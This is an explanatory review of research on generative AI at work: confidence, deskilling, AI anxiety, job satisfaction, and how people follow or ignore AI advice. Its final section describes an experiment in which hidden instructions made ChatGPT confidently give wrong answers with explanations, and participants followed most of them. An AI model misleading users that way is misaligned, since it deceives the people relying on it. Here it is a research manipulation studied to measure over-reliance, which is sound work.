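Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral candidate at Middlesex University in England, published *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation* in the American Psychological Association journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in April 2026. She recruited 1,923 working adults through LinkedIn, online forums, professional networks and direct invitations, AfroTech reports. The participants used any language model they liked for tasks such as prioritising competing projects, revising a plan when the constraints changed and interpreting ambiguous data.

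In Baldeo's study, participants who accepted the AI's suggestions with little revision reported less confidence in their own independent reasoning than those who changed the suggestions more. This resembles Yin's result, with seven times as many participants. However, Baldeo's study cannot show that accepting AI output lowers confidence, because participants decided for themselves how much to edit, and people who already trust their own reasoning have more reason to change what an AI suggests.

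The participants also volunteered, and Baldeo deliberately sought people who already used AI in their daily work, so the study cannot show how they compare with colleagues who never use it. Baldeo told *Time* that the effect of AI on thinking "really doesn't have to do with the tool itself", which is a stronger claim than these results support. Baldeo is chief executive of ID Quotient Advisory Group, which publicised the study.

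Other research makes it plausible that workers' confidence comes first and affects how they use AI. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions of using generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in their own ability reported more critical thinking, while those with more confidence in the AI reported less, according to Fortune (2025). Francis Xavier's third study, since accepted for publication as *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making* (Francis Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, 2026), looked at whether people changed a decision after seeing an AI's advice. People with low creative self-efficacy were the most likely to follow the advice if they were also highly mindful and cooperative in outlook. Confident, independent-minded people tended to resist it.

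These studies and Yin's experiment give some support to the loop in which a handler who doubts their own judgment defers to the software and then doubts their judgment more. Yin's team showed that copying can lower confidence, and Francis Xavier and colleagues found that less confident people were in some cases more willing to follow AI advice. However, the studies involved different tasks and different kinds of confidence.

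### Four different beliefs

The studies use similar words for different beliefs, and one can change without the others changing. Yin's participants rated their ability to do a particular writing task without AI. The employees in China responded to ten general statements, such as "As long as I try hard, I can always solve difficult problems". Francis Xavier asked about creative ability, and Baldeo asked about independent reasoning.

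Suppose the imaginary claims handler spends a year approving an AI's recommendations. Afterwards, the handler is less sure of being able to read a thick file alone, but still believes that hard work solves most problems and feels as creative as ever, perhaps because the job never called for much creativity. Yin's measure would show a loss of confidence, while the general statements and the creative measure would show no change. All three results would be correct, but only the first would bear directly on whether the handler can catch the AI's mistakes.

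General self-efficacy scores are particularly hard to interpret in a study of AI because a questionnaire item about solving difficult problems does not specify whether AI is available. A worker who agrees with the item may be thinking of problems that they now solve with a chatbot, in which case the score partly reflects AI self-efficacy. *A study of the impact of AI-employee collaboration on employee innovation behavior* suggests, as a hypothesis, that good experiences with AI may also raise people's general confidence at work.

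It also matters when confidence is measured. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, distinguish people's confidence when deciding whether to take an AI's advice from their confidence afterwards. A claims handler may start a claim unsure of the right decision, read the software's recommendation and finish feeling certain. A survey given only at the end would miss the doubt that led the handler to rely on the software.

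### Unearned confidence

AI may also make workers overconfident, which for an insurer may be a greater danger than falling confidence. Suppose a claims handler gets 80 of every 100 claims right when working alone and 92 right with the software. If the handler credits all 92 to personal skill, they overestimate their own accuracy by 12 claims in every 100. Nobody notices while the software is running. When it breaks down, the handler works at the usual speed and makes 20 mistakes in every 100 claims instead of the 8 or so they expect.

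Confidence can also rise without any improvement. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, access to an AI made people more confident in their answers even though the AI was often wrong. Fluent explanations may be part of the reason, because readers can easily mistake an argument that reads well for one they have understood.

The high self-efficacy of heavy AI users in China is therefore not necessarily good news. Those employees were also more willing to take risks at work, such as trying a new method that might fail. Han and colleagues regard this willingness as useful for innovation, and it often will be. But the survey did not test whether the employees could do what they felt able to do. If some of their confidence reflected the software's abilities rather than their own, some of the risks they were willing to take were larger than they realised.

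Low confidence may also be right or wrong. A handler who has lost the ability to read a file is right to doubt themselves, and the doubt is useful because it gives them a reason to ask a colleague for help. But the same doubt may lead a handler who can still read the file to accept a bad refusal that they could have caught. The pasters in Yin's experiment could almost certainly still write as well as before, so their new doubts were probably mistaken, unless they had overrated themselves at the start.

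An employer can tell these cases apart only by measuring both belief and skill. It could give a claims handler 20 old claims with known answers, first asking how many they expect to settle correctly without the software. A handler who predicts 18 and gets 13 is overconfident, while one who predicts 11 and gets 17 is underconfident. On a confidence questionnaire alone, the first handler would seem to be doing better than the second, who settled more claims correctly.

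### Whether skills decline as well

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

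Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. That is about six fewer patients per 100, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 fewer.

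After three months, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looks like, but they may have got used to the AI directing their attention and searched less actively when it was off. The review criticises the study for not assigning patients or periods at random. The patients in the later months may have been different, or detection may have been falling anyway.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

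| Study | Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had access to it. Their detection rate afterwards was not significantly different from their rate at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed in any phase.

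Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when the researchers measured their performance in the others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital planning to remove its AI, but not one whose doctors use AI on most days and must sometimes work without it, as a claims handler must when the software fails.

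The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real decline in performance. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a decline. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Of all 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

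Two other studies offer evidence against a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady over three years after AI was introduced, though they note that doctors may improve over such a long period for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on later quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

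For office work, the closest evidence concerns people learning something new. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library (a collection of ready-made code). Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

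How people used the assistant seemed to matter here too. Programmers who asked it to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write all the code. But as in Baldeo's study, participants chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the task, and programmers who learned less may catch up after using the library every day for six months.

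The colonoscopy results suggest that experienced doctors could lose a skill they already have, whereas the programmers failed to gain a new one. A firm that gives trainees AI from their first day may have the second problem without seeing a decline, because the trainees have no earlier performance to compare against. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a theoretical review, which concludes that handing mental work to AI can erode specific learned skills but that people's basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient.

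### Evidence that would settle the question

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of how people use AI, even across millions of conversations, capture tasks and outputs but not whether the user could now do the task alone. Controlled studies come closer to measuring that ability, but they cover narrower groups of people, and their results depend heavily on how the AI interacts with participants. Fan concludes that existing measurements cannot determine whether AI is eroding skill formation across the population.

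Fan proposes linking people's AI usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their ability. Researchers would also vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's own attempt, to separate the effect of having access to AI from the effect of having it do the work.

An insurer could run a version of this with its claims handlers. It would randomly assign them to work without the software, to see its recommendation before deciding each claim, or to decide first and then see the recommendation. Every few months for at least a year, all the handlers would predict how many of a set of old claims they would get right without the software, then settle those claims without it. The insurer would need to include both trainees and veterans and to track who quits, since the handlers who have lost the most confidence may be the first to leave.

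The trial could also help to distinguish the tool view from the management view if half of each group had a quota of 40 claims a day and the other half 60. A loss of skill or confidence at both quotas would support the tool view, while a loss only at 60 would suggest that the workload caused it. If confidence fell but test results held steady, the handlers would be doubting an ability they still had, and the insurer could start by showing them their scores.

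## Whether AI makes workers anxious and dissatisfied

Large surveys mostly find that people who work with AI are about as satisfied with their jobs as people who do not. Smaller studies repeatedly find that AI makes some workers anxious, including some who like the tools. Both findings can be true, because AI can worry and encourage the same person, and an average across thousands of people can hide those who lost the part of the job they enjoyed.

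### How researchers measure AI anxiety

Researchers usually measure AI anxiety by asking people how far they agree with a series of statements. A well-known set is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale by Wang and Wang (2022), whose 21 statements cover four kinds of worry:

- *Learning*: feeling anxious about having to learn how an AI product works.
- *Job replacement*: for example, "I am afraid that an AI technique may replace humans", which Mao and Zhou (2026), in *The double-edged mechanism of organizational AI adoption on employee creativity*, put to Chinese employees.
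- *Sociotechnical blindness*: fear that people will misuse AI or lose control of it.
- *AI configuration*: finding humanlike machines frightening.

Someone can score high on job replacement without expecting to lose their own job. The imaginary claims handler could agree that AI may replace humans and still feel sure that the insurer will always need someone to take angry phone calls. The same group of statements covers worries that AI will make people lazy or dependent, which have little to do with losing a job.

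*Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety among employees in the age of innovation* (Alsudays, 2026) reviewed 30 studies with 11,638 participants in total, selected from 1,601 search results. Fourteen of the studies took place in China alone and six in Türkiye, and about a third concerned healthcare. Most measured AI anxiety in general, without separating fear of losing a job from fear of failing to learn.

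That distinction seems to matter, because Alsudays found that researchers tended to connect general AI anxiety with behaviour, such as willingness to adopt AI, and the more specific fears more strongly with strain, such as emotional exhaustion. Alsudays also notes that researchers have mostly treated AI anxiety as a threat and may have overlooked its positive side. For example, a handler who worries about falling behind may sign up for a course.

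The review does not combine the results into an overall estimate, so it cannot show how strong these links are. It also cannot show how many workers are anxious, because the studies it covers were not designed to count them. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a more useful source for that, a representative survey of 5,742 Finnish employees from 2023. In the survey, 17% feared that they would not learn to use new technology well enough. The question covered all new technology, so the share who feared this about AI in particular may have been lower.

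### Two opposite effects

Huang (2024), in *A Study of the Double-edged Sword Effect of Organizational AI Adoption*, surveyed 314 knowledge workers at information technology firms in south-eastern China. Employees whose firms used AI more were slightly more confident that they could take on new and wider tasks (role breadth self-efficacy), but also slightly more anxious about AI. Confident employees reported higher well-being at work, and anxious ones reported lower.

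AI adoption could therefore affect well-being through both confidence and anxiety. The size of each effect is the strength of the link from adoption to the feeling, multiplied by the strength of the link from the feeling to well-being. Huang estimated the effect through confidence at +0.043 and the effect through anxiety at −0.021, so the gain was about twice the loss. Both effects are small, and the margin of error for the loss extends almost to zero. The overall correlation between adoption and well-being was 0.19, so differences in adoption accounted for less than 4% of the differences in well-being.

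Huang also asked people how much they saw AI as a threat to their careers. Among those who felt more threatened, AI adoption was more strongly linked to anxiety and less strongly linked to confidence. The same software may therefore affect colleagues differently, depending on how threatened they feel. But this was a survey, and AI may not have caused either feeling. For example, growing firms may buy more AI and also give their staff wider roles, which could itself affect confidence and anxiety.

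Mao and Zhou found a similar pattern when they surveyed 400 employees twice, a month apart. They measured creativity instead of well-being, and confidence in using AI (AI self-efficacy) instead of confidence in wider roles. Adoption was associated with lower creativity through fear of replacement (−0.092) and higher creativity through AI self-efficacy (+0.123). The two paths nearly cancelled out, and the overall correlation between adoption and creativity was only 0.03. A researcher who had measured only this correlation might have concluded that AI made no difference to these employees.

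Managers seemed to affect which path was stronger. The link between AI adoption and fear of replacement was 0.17 where employees said their manager shared decisions and gave them autonomy, and 0.54 where managers did this less. This supports the management view, although managers who share decisions may also tend to work at firms where jobs are safer anyway.

In *Corporate sustainability and artificial intelligence-enabled workforce transformation*, Wu (2026) surveyed 530 Chinese employees and also found a hopeful path and a fearful one. On the fearful path, employees with more AI anxiety tended to report more job insecurity, and those with more job insecurity tended to report lower well-being.

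### Whether confidence protects people from job insecurity

If confident workers worry less about AI, employers could reduce job insecurity by building workers' confidence. Two studies from China give conflicting evidence on whether this is likely to work. Both measured general self-efficacy, such as confidence in dealing with unexpected events, rather than confidence in using AI.

Fu and Zhang (2026) surveyed 411 employees for *The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity* and found that self-efficacy protects against job insecurity. Insecurity was lowest among people who reported somewhat more AI use than average, and higher among those who reported less or more. Among employees with high self-efficacy, moderate use was associated with a larger fall in insecurity and heavy use with a smaller rise. Fu and Zhang attribute this to confident people regarding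 AI as a challenge they can manage.

The U-shaped pattern is slight. Including it in the model raised the explained share of differences in insecurity from 6.2% to 6.9%. Some of the statements also measure something other than insecurity. An employee who expected the organisation to demand "stronger work abilities" in future scored as more insecure, but an ambitious employee might look forward to that.

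Liu and Ye, in *The forgotten middle*, studied 392 employees of Chinese online retailers that sell abroad. People who used AI more felt less secure at every level of self-efficacy. The link was strongest among people with moderate self-efficacy (0.44), compared with those with low (0.30) or high (0.28) self-efficacy. Liu and Ye suggest that moderate confidence may make people more watchful and so more stressed. Insecure employees also received lower performance ratings from their supervisors.

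However, Liu and Ye report three correlations that cannot all be true of the same people: 0.51 between AI use and insecurity, 0.60 between AI use and self-efficacy, and −0.71 between insecurity and self-efficacy. If people who use AI more tend to be both more insecure and more confident, insecurity and confidence cannot have such a strong negative correlation. Given the first two figures, the third can be no lower than about −0.39. At least one of the three is wrong, which makes the finding about moderate self-efficacy hard to trust.

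Fu and Zhang's analysis cannot settle the matter either, because they tested only for a protective effect that grows or shrinks steadily as self-efficacy rises and would have missed a peak in the middle. The studies also differ on the more basic question of whether insecurity rises with AI. In Fu and Zhang's sample, insecurity was slightly lower where there was more AI (a correlation of −0.16), but in Liu and Ye's it was much higher. One reason may be that Fu and Zhang asked partly about the technology the company had introduced, while Liu and Ye asked mainly about people's own use of it.

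Even if confidence protects workers from worry, it does not make their jobs more secure. If an insurer plans to close half its claims department, a confidence course may calm a claims handler without making them any less likely to lose their job.

### Five psychological costs at a Danish software company

*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports on interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company about a year after it began introducing AI. Unlike questionnaires, interviews let people raise worries that researchers had not thought to ask about. The company, which the paper calls SoftHouse, has 1,200 employees and makes software for areas such as public health and taxation, where a failure can have legal or safety consequences.

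SoftHouse began using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in January 2025, but abandoned it three months later because of poor code quality and switched to Claude tools. AI use was voluntary, but the company encouraged teams to experiment and share what they learned, appointed "AI ambassadors" and asked staff to place themselves on a five-level scale of AI maturity, from novice to user of AI agents. A year later, it had missed its target of having half its engineers adopt AI.

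Alami and colleagues identified five psychological costs:

- *Uncertainty distress*: the tools changed faster than people could settle into a way of working with them.
- *Accountability anxiety*: people had to answer for AI output that they could not fully understand or vouch for. As one senior engineer put it, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong".
- *Cognitive load intensification*: checking and justifying the AI's output took extra mental effort.
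- *Craft identity disruption*: AI took over the activity by which people defined themselves. One engineer had always identified as a person who writes code, but now felt like one who "prompts an AI and then reads the code".
- *Meaning and satisfaction erosion*: people felt less pride and enjoyment in what they delivered.

Accountability anxiety can occur even when everyone knows who is responsible. The engineers knew they would have to answer for the code but could not always judge it. The claims handler is in the same position when signing a refusal after reading only a summary. Unclear rules about which uses of AI were allowed added to the anxiety at SoftHouse, where a project manager had heard colleagues say they avoided AI in case they unknowingly broke a rule.

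The costs varied greatly between roles. The table shows how many people in each role described each cost at least once.

| Cost | Software engineers (10) | Testers (3) | Architects (3) | Senior management (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Accountability anxiety | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cognitive load intensification | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft identity disruption | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
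| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Alami and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on which work AI takes over. Engineers had built their careers on writing code, which AI now did for them. Testers evaluate software, and one enjoyed using AI to find gaps in the tests. Architects could now build prototypes without waiting for a programmer. One was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket", but complained that AI was taking away the fun parts of the job.

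The researchers found little evidence that anyone opposed AI. The problems arose at every level of use, from people whose clients barely allowed it to people who ran AI agents. An employer therefore cannot assume that staff who use the tools willingly are content, because someone can use AI all day and agree that it helps but still miss what their job used to be.

The interviews partly support both the tool view and the management view. The researchers attribute the problems to AI itself and say that the company's pressure to adopt it and its unclear rules made them worse. A test manager called it offensive to measure people's AI maturity and believed that fear was motivating colleagues to use AI. Abolishing the maturity scale would not give SoftHouse's engineers back the work of writing code.

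Some people coped by setting aside time to code by hand so they wouldn't lose the skill. Others came to see their job as delivering software, whoever or whatever wrote it. A lead engineer, asked how they dealt with the extra mental burden, replied, "I don't. I just keep going".

The study shows that these experiences occur, but not how common or severe they are. The 21 participants volunteered through the director of the company's AI programme, who was also one of them. Nineteen had worked in the industry for at least ten years, so they had more of an established craft to lose than a recent graduate would. The interviewers asked directly about concerns and about being responsible for code that people had not written, so it is less surprising that all ten engineers described accountability anxiety. When Alami and colleagues showed their findings to 12 participants, most recognised their own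 experience in them.

### Evidence closer to cause and effect

A few studies come closer to showing how AI itself affects workers, because they follow the same people for years or compare workers who received AI at different times.

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), by Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella, compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI between 2000 and 2020. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, and found no significant harm to job satisfaction, life satisfaction or mental health. Exposed workers rated their health slightly better than before, particularly those with less formal education, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding. They also worked about half an hour less per week.

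This reassuring result depends partly on how the researchers measured exposure to AI. When they used workers' own reports of AI in their jobs instead of inferring it from occupation, they found small negative effects on job and life satisfaction. In 2023, IZA, an institute for labour economics, summarised an earlier version of the study as showing lower job and life satisfaction, though no harm to mental health. The data also end two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI.

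Another study of older AI also found no harm. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, matched a Chinese household survey with city-level data on industrial AI. Workers had better mental health in cities where industry had moved further towards AI, which the researchers attributed partly to changes in wages and work intensity. An AI system that takes over heavy or dangerous factory work may affect workers quite differently from one that writes an engineer's code.

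The best field evidence on generative AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. Because the rollout was gradual, they could compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most.

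Some of the strain of the job also eased. Customers became more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often. An earlier version of the paper found that agents with access, especially new ones, were less likely to quit, although the company may have given access first to people it expected to stay. These findings are encouraging evidence for the benefit view, but the researchers did not ask agents whether they were satisfied or anxious. Agents may still have worried that the assistant would soon handle the chats alone.

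Official records can show whether such fears have come true. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. If chatbots had already been pushing many of these people out of work, the effect should have appeared in the records. However, the records don't measure how the workers felt, and they cover only the first two years or so after ChatGPT appeared.

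In the Finnish survey, Bryson and colleagues found no systematic link between how intensively people used AI and how satisfied they were with their jobs. People who worked with AI were more engaged (more enthusiastic and energetic at work), especially those for whom AI was essential. Earlier studies often found that satisfaction rose with exposure to AI, or rose and then fell at high levels of exposure. But many of those studies relied on reviews that employees chose to post online, and inferred AI use from people's occupations.

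The Finnish survey may have found no link partly because few people used AI in 2023. Only 585 respondents worked with it personally, and only 99 said it was entirely true that AI was essential to their work. Bryson and colleagues acknowledge that such small numbers make an effect hard to detect. They also suggest that Finland's strong safety net may reduce the effect of new technology on workers. If so, workers elsewhere may fare worse. The link with engagement has a similar problem to the Chinese survey of self-efficacy, since enthusiastic employees may be the ones who volunteer to work with AI.

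*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in 27 European Union countries, found slightly lower financial security and life satisfaction among people with more exposure to AI at work. Exposure included software that allocates work and tracks employees automatically, so some of the difference may come from being managed by AI rather than from using it. The data did not support the idea that AI lowers well-being by making people feel threatened, and the study's model explained almost none of the differences in how threatened people felt.

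What happens to the time AI saves may matter more than how much workers use AI. In a representative survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that workers largely spent the time they saved on leisure during working hours and did not produce more. Workers who saved time were more satisfied even when their output stayed the same, but they could lose this benefit if their employer noticed the spare time and raised targets. If AI does the fulfilling part of a job, people may also spend more of their day on the rest. Relatively few of the Korean workers were clearly better off in both their time and their tasks.

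Results for burnout are less favourable. *Letter to the editor (March 22, 2026)* (2026), which discusses a study of remote workers, cites research in which physicians who often used AI had 20% higher odds of burnout. If 40 in 100 other physicians were burnt out, about 44 in 100 frequent users would be. Exhausted physicians may turn to AI for help, so the link does not show that AI caused their burnout.

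### The claim that 82% of scientists became less satisfied

The most striking figure on AI and job satisfaction is that 82% of scientists supposedly became less satisfied with their work because AI had taken over the creative part, but nobody should rely on the paper that reported it. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in late 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT economics doctoral student, described a randomised introduction of AI among 1,018 scientists at a large American company that developed new materials. The scientists also supposedly discovered 44% more materials.

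The paper attracted wide press coverage and praise from two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with them, and they took these to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be removed from the public server where Toner-Rodgers had posted it and withdrawn from consideration at a journal. MIT also said he was no longer at the university.

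People still cite the figure, partly because the story behind it is plausible. The engineers at SoftHouse described a similar loss, but their interviews cannot replace the missing experiment, and no sound study has found dissatisfaction on anything like this scale.

### Separating the use of AI from the fear of losing a job to it

A claims handler who approves AI recommendations may be unhappy because the work is dull, or because the software might soon approve claims without anyone's help. More interesting work would address the boredom, but only a credible promise of job security would address the fear of being replaced. Most of the surveys cannot separate the two causes, because the people who use AI the most tend to do work that AI might take over.

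Researchers could measure use and fear separately, as the Finnish survey did. Fear that technology would replace people's work stayed stable in Finland between 2018 and 2023, although AI advanced quickly. People who had this fear were no more likely than others to later change occupation, return to education or leave work. In 2023, 71% of Finnish employees said that their workplace did not use AI, so someone can fear AI without having used it. Comparing fearful and unworried people among both users and non-users would show whether dissatisfaction is linked to using AI or to fearing it. It would not show whether the fear or the dissatisfaction came first, since unhappy workers may be more likely to become fearful.

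An experiment could do better by varying the two independently. Suppose the insurer has 40 branches and randomly chooses 20 to receive the software. It then randomly chooses ten branches with the software and ten without it, and gives their staff a written guarantee that nobody will lose their job for two years. Before the software arrives and every few months afterwards, staff rate their satisfaction and mental health. They also answer separate questions about losing their own job, learning the software and enjoying their daily tasks.

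Suppose satisfaction averages 7.0 out of 10 in branches with neither the software nor the guarantee, 7.2 in those with only the guarantee, and 6.4 in those with only the software. The average in branches with both would then indicate the cause of the drop. If it were 7.2, the software would not lower satisfaction when jobs were safe, so fear of losing them would explain the whole drop. If it were 6.6, the software would lower satisfaction by 0.6 points with or without the guarantee, so the cause would be the work itself.

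The guarantee would have to be believable, which may be difficult at a company that has recently cut jobs. Staff in branches without the software might hear about it and start to worry, which would make the software's effect look smaller than it was. All the branches would need the same quota of claims, or the insurer could mistake the strain of a higher target for an effect of the software. The guarantee could also remove the fear of dismissal without restoring what the engineers at SoftHouse missed. Alami and colleagues warn that reassuring people about their jobs may do nothing for those whose work no longer feels like their own.

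## How often people follow wrong AI advice, and how often they ignore good advice

People often follow wrong AI advice and often ignore good advice, and the same person can do both within an hour. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that people who asked a chatbot for help with reasoning problems followed its wrong answers about four times in five. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave too little weight to software that was more accurate than most of them, and that their diagnoses did not improve on average.

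### How experimenters measure the two errors

The simplest measure is how often people do what the AI recommends. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that this measure cannot separate people who took the advice from people who had already reached the same answer. If the imaginary claims handler's decisions match the software's on 93 claims out of 100, the handler may be copying the software or may have reached the same decisions independently.

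Experimenters can tell the difference by asking for a decision before the person sees the advice and again afterwards. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues defined two measures for this design, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the right answer.
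- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person held firm.

Perfect judgment would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A low score on the first indicates under-reliance, and a low score on the second indicates over-reliance. The two scores need to be read together, because someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes, those cases give no clear sign of reliance.

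Suppose the handler first decides whether to pay or refuse each of 100 claims, and each claim has one correct answer. The handler then sees the software's recommendation for each claim and makes a final decision.

| Handler's first decision | Software | Claims | What the handler does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | Keeps the decision | 74 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | Switches on 12 | 12 |
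| Right | Wrong | 6 | Holds firm on 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Keeps the decision | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The handler makes 89 right decisions, more than the 80 they would have made alone but one fewer than the software's 90. With perfect judgment about when to switch, they would have made 96.

The handler got four claims wrong by ignoring good advice and three by following bad advice. Over-reliance looks like the bigger problem when measured by rate, because the handler gave in to half of the bad advice and resisted only a quarter of the good advice. Ignoring good advice still led to more errors because the handler had more chances to do it.

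*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore followed about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice. Rejecting right advice still did more damage, because the AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong. At most 64% of participants' judgments can have been right, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. Supporters of the benefit view worry about this kind of loss.

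How often people follow wrong AI advice or ignore good advice varies widely between tasks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams who answered questions with help from AI. They missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and AI misled them on only 1.7% of the questions they had got right at first. Some strong teams ignored AI too often, while some weak teams followed it too often.

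Both of Schemmer's measures require knowing what a person first decided without AI, which few workplaces record. Researchers have also paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found 13 studies that measured over-reliance on its own and 8 that measured under-reliance. About ten used each of the relative measures.

### Shaw and Nave's first experiment

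Shaw and Nave gave people seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind quickly is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

The researchers recruited 359 people through a university laboratory and randomly chose 121 to work without AI. The other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) on the same screen. They could consult it as much as they liked or not at all, and they entered their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random for each problem. It stated both confidently, with a short explanation.

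Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed the advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

People without AI answered 45.8% of problems correctly. People with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including problems where they didn't open the chat. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence of cognitive surrender, since people's accuracy rose and fell with the AI's.

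The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, for the reason *Explain To Decide* gives. The chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided, and Shaw and Nave did not ask people for an answer before offering the advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the problems, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong. If the advice mattered only when they looked at it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on those problems (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By this rough estimate, out of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, about 27 would otherwise have been right, and most of the rest would have been wrong anyway.

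That is still a large effect, and it occurred without a quota, deadline or manager, so the management view cannot explain all over-reliance. In two further experiments in the same paper, neither a time limit nor payment combined with feedback eliminated the pattern.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, their accuracy rose by only about 5 points. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, which suggests they seldom noticed the errors. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to.

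The experiment used trick questions, so it may overstate how often people miss mistakes in ordinary work. A wrong policy date lacks the intuitive appeal of "10 cents". But a handler has to search a thick file to check the date, while participants had everything they needed to solve the puzzle in front of them.

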